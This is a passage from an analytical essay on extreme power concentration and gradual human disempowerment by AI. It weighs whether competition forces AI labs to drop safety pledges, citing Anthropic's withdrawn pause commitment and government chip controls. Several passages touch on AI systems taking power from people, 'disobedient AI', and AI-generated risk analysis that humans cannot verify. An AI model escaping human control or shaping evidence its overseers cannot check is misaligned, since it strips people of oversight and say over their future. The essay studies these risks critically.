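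80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the danger of a small elite taking control among the world's most pressing problems, because almost everyone else would lose any meaningful say over their future. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued that more gradual processes, as well as coups, could leave such an elite in charge.

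Kulveit and colleagues accept that power may gather in a few hands, but think much of it could pass to AI systems at the expense of people generally. In their account of the state, citizens may keep voting while the important decisions move away "from citizens and even politicians". *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* calls this a power shift, in which many actors would still hold power but none of them would be human. It takes no firm view on which outcome is more likely.

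In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that if developers learn to make AI systems do what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI. He expects the few people in charge of the leading states and companies to keep their power, partly because truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. But he accepts that an elite might let competition run its course and end up with everything without ever trying to seize it. This is close to Mau's view that owners are subject to competition and gain from it as a class.

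Davidson also sketches a scenario in which he would be wrong. There might be some twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other companies adapting the leaders' products. People who handed more decisions to AI would get ahead of those who did not, and would come to believe whatever justified doing so. Most would prefer AI that played down the danger. Cautious people could keep some wealth only by using the same systems, and they would become a shrinking minority.

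Both sides therefore accept much the same mechanism. They disagree about whether the people at the top could act otherwise and survive, but survival means different things for a company and for the person running it. A laboratory that slowed down might lose its lead but stay in business, and its chief executive might lose the job but would remain very rich. Mau's propertyless workers obey because they need a wage to live, and nobody who runs a large AI company is in that position. Competition constrains the office much more than the person who holds it. The outcome may be hard to change if a successor would behave the same way, but the current chief executive is still not as helpless as a dismissed assessor.

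### What the laboratories have said and done

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it published a promise to pause and later withdrew it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Around the same time, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without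 comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. The company calls this a collective action problem, and it has the same structure as the game between the two insurers.

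A company has an interest in describing its choices as forced, so the details matter more than the general claim. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise to pause because of pressure it expected, much as a freight company might automate on a rumour about its rivals. The usual defence is that waiting would be too late, but a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and because Anthropic withdrew its promise beforehand, nobody will learn how hard keeping it would have been.

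The same document shows that Anthropic thinks competition leaves it a good deal to decide. One column lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons, detailed logs of its internal AI development, and risk reports that outside experts review. Many of the plans in this column are public goals rather than firm commitments. Another column lists what the whole industry should do, such as protecting models so well that even teams backed by leading states would be unlikely to steal or misuse them. Anthropic does not promise to follow this second list on its own, but it undertakes to stay in line with it when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

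Outsiders have been less forgiving. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now regard all such promises by AI labs as worthless. If they are right, the withdrawal also made it harder for the next company to restrain itself, because rivals will not believe its promises.

Companies have sometimes delayed releases. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. By the time Claude went on general sale in March 2023, Anthropic had lost the chance to be first with the public. It kept its place in the industry, though, and by August 2025 its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year.

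OpenAI postponed a model in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it in early August, without obvious harm to the business. But the model was free for anyone to download, and the delay lasted only weeks. The two cases suggest that a company can survive a delay of some months, but they don't show whether one could pause for two years while its rivals continued.

Stopping would cost Anthropic far more today than it did in 2022. In November 2025 the company committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, roughly six times its annualized revenue that August. A supplier might renegotiate such a contract, but a company that signs one has to keep growing to pay for it.

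Semafor quotes a board member who defended the looser safety policy as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The company declined to commit itself in advance to stopping, but it made heavy commitments to its suppliers. Nobody forced any particular contract on it, though a competitor might well have bought the computing power if it had not. The contracts will now make its next decision harder. Mau's remark that capital's power partly results from its own exercise fits this case well.

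Other companies have more room to slow down. Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. Many investors disliked this, but advertising revenue covered the losses, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. An owner who can lose that much on headsets could afford to be much more cautious about AI. Google DeepMind also has a very profitable parent company. Money would not recover a lost lead, but when the richest companies say that nobody can slow down alone, their claim partly reflects how much they are willing to give up.

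Formal authority can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The board did not say it wanted to slow the company down, so this is poor evidence about safety in particular. It does illustrate Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people who stand in the way lose their positions, and that staff may be the ones who remove them.

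### Governments and the terms of competition

Governments can change what competition rewards. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the controls a year later. In a 2024 interview Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

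The controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. But if Liang was right, one government's decision has held back a leading laboratory more than any laboratory's own promise has so far. So at least a government that controls the supply of chips can influence competition in AI.

The chip controls, however, slow a rival and leave American companies free to go as fast as they like. Competition can lead a government to use this kind of power, just as it can lead a firm to cut its prices. It would be much stronger evidence that leaders have a choice if the United States slowed its own companies while China continued, or if the two countries agreed to slow down together. The controls may make that easier to test. If Chinese laboratories fall further behind, American officials will have more room to be cautious. If they don't use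 it, it will be hard to believe that fear of China was all that had been stopping them.

A company that cannot act alone can still ask for a rule that binds everyone. In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx describes how 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, petitioned for legislation in 1863. They deplored the conditions of the children who worked for them, but said that competition prevented manufacturers from ending the abuses by agreement. Marx cites them as evidence that competition compels individual owners whatever their intentions. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the following year.

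Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Outsiders can check whether it means this by comparing the laws the company says it wants with the laws its lobbyists support. If a company blames competition for its conduct but opposes a rule that would relieve the competitive pressure, it can no longer use competition as an excuse.

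### Sharing out responsibility

This suggests that compulsion comes in degrees, and English law treats it roughly that way. Someone who commits a crime under a threat of death or serious injury may plead duress if they had no reasonable way out. But in 2005 the House of Lords ruled that people who choose to associate with criminals cannot use this defence if they should have foreseen the risk of such threats. So how much a threat excuses someone depends partly on how they came to be exposed to it.

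We can ask the same about the automated insurer. The assessor who trains the software that will replace her could refuse, but she would lose her income and someone else would do the work, so she bears very little responsibility. A director who votes to stop hiring trainees has more choice, since he would lose at most a well-paid post by refusing, and so he bears more responsibility. If he also sits on the committee of an industry association that opposes a law requiring human review, he bears more still, because he is helping to maintain the pressure that he says leaves him no choice. A minister who could propose the law has the most choice of anyone in the example, though she may lose an election over it.

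Ten insurers can together automate their industry even if each can truthfully say it would have happened without them. So nobody can escape responsibility just by passing the test Zwetsloot and Dafoe used for structural risks, which is whether the result would have been the same if any one agent had acted differently. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that people who contribute to an unjust process through ordinary, lawful behaviour may not deserve blame for it, but share a responsibility to join with others in changing it. Their share is larger if they have more power over the process or gain more from it. This gives Mau's view of owners a practical meaning without implying that they planned anything.

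It also answers part of the worry that a theory of impersonal power excuses everyone. Competition limits what a laboratory can do because acting differently would bring losses, and those losses are not the same for a small start-up, a company that has promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity, and the American government. The sceptics are right that people who mention the limit but not the size of the losses are usually those with the most to lose from a change.

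Leaders may not always be able to act otherwise. Anthropic warns that once AI systems can replace its researchers, those systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and that it would then have to suspect the evidence. Davidson's argument that leaders could protect themselves depends on their having advisers they can trust. An executive who signs a risk report that no human can check has less control than the signature suggests. But someone who was still able to check such reports will have decided to rely on them.
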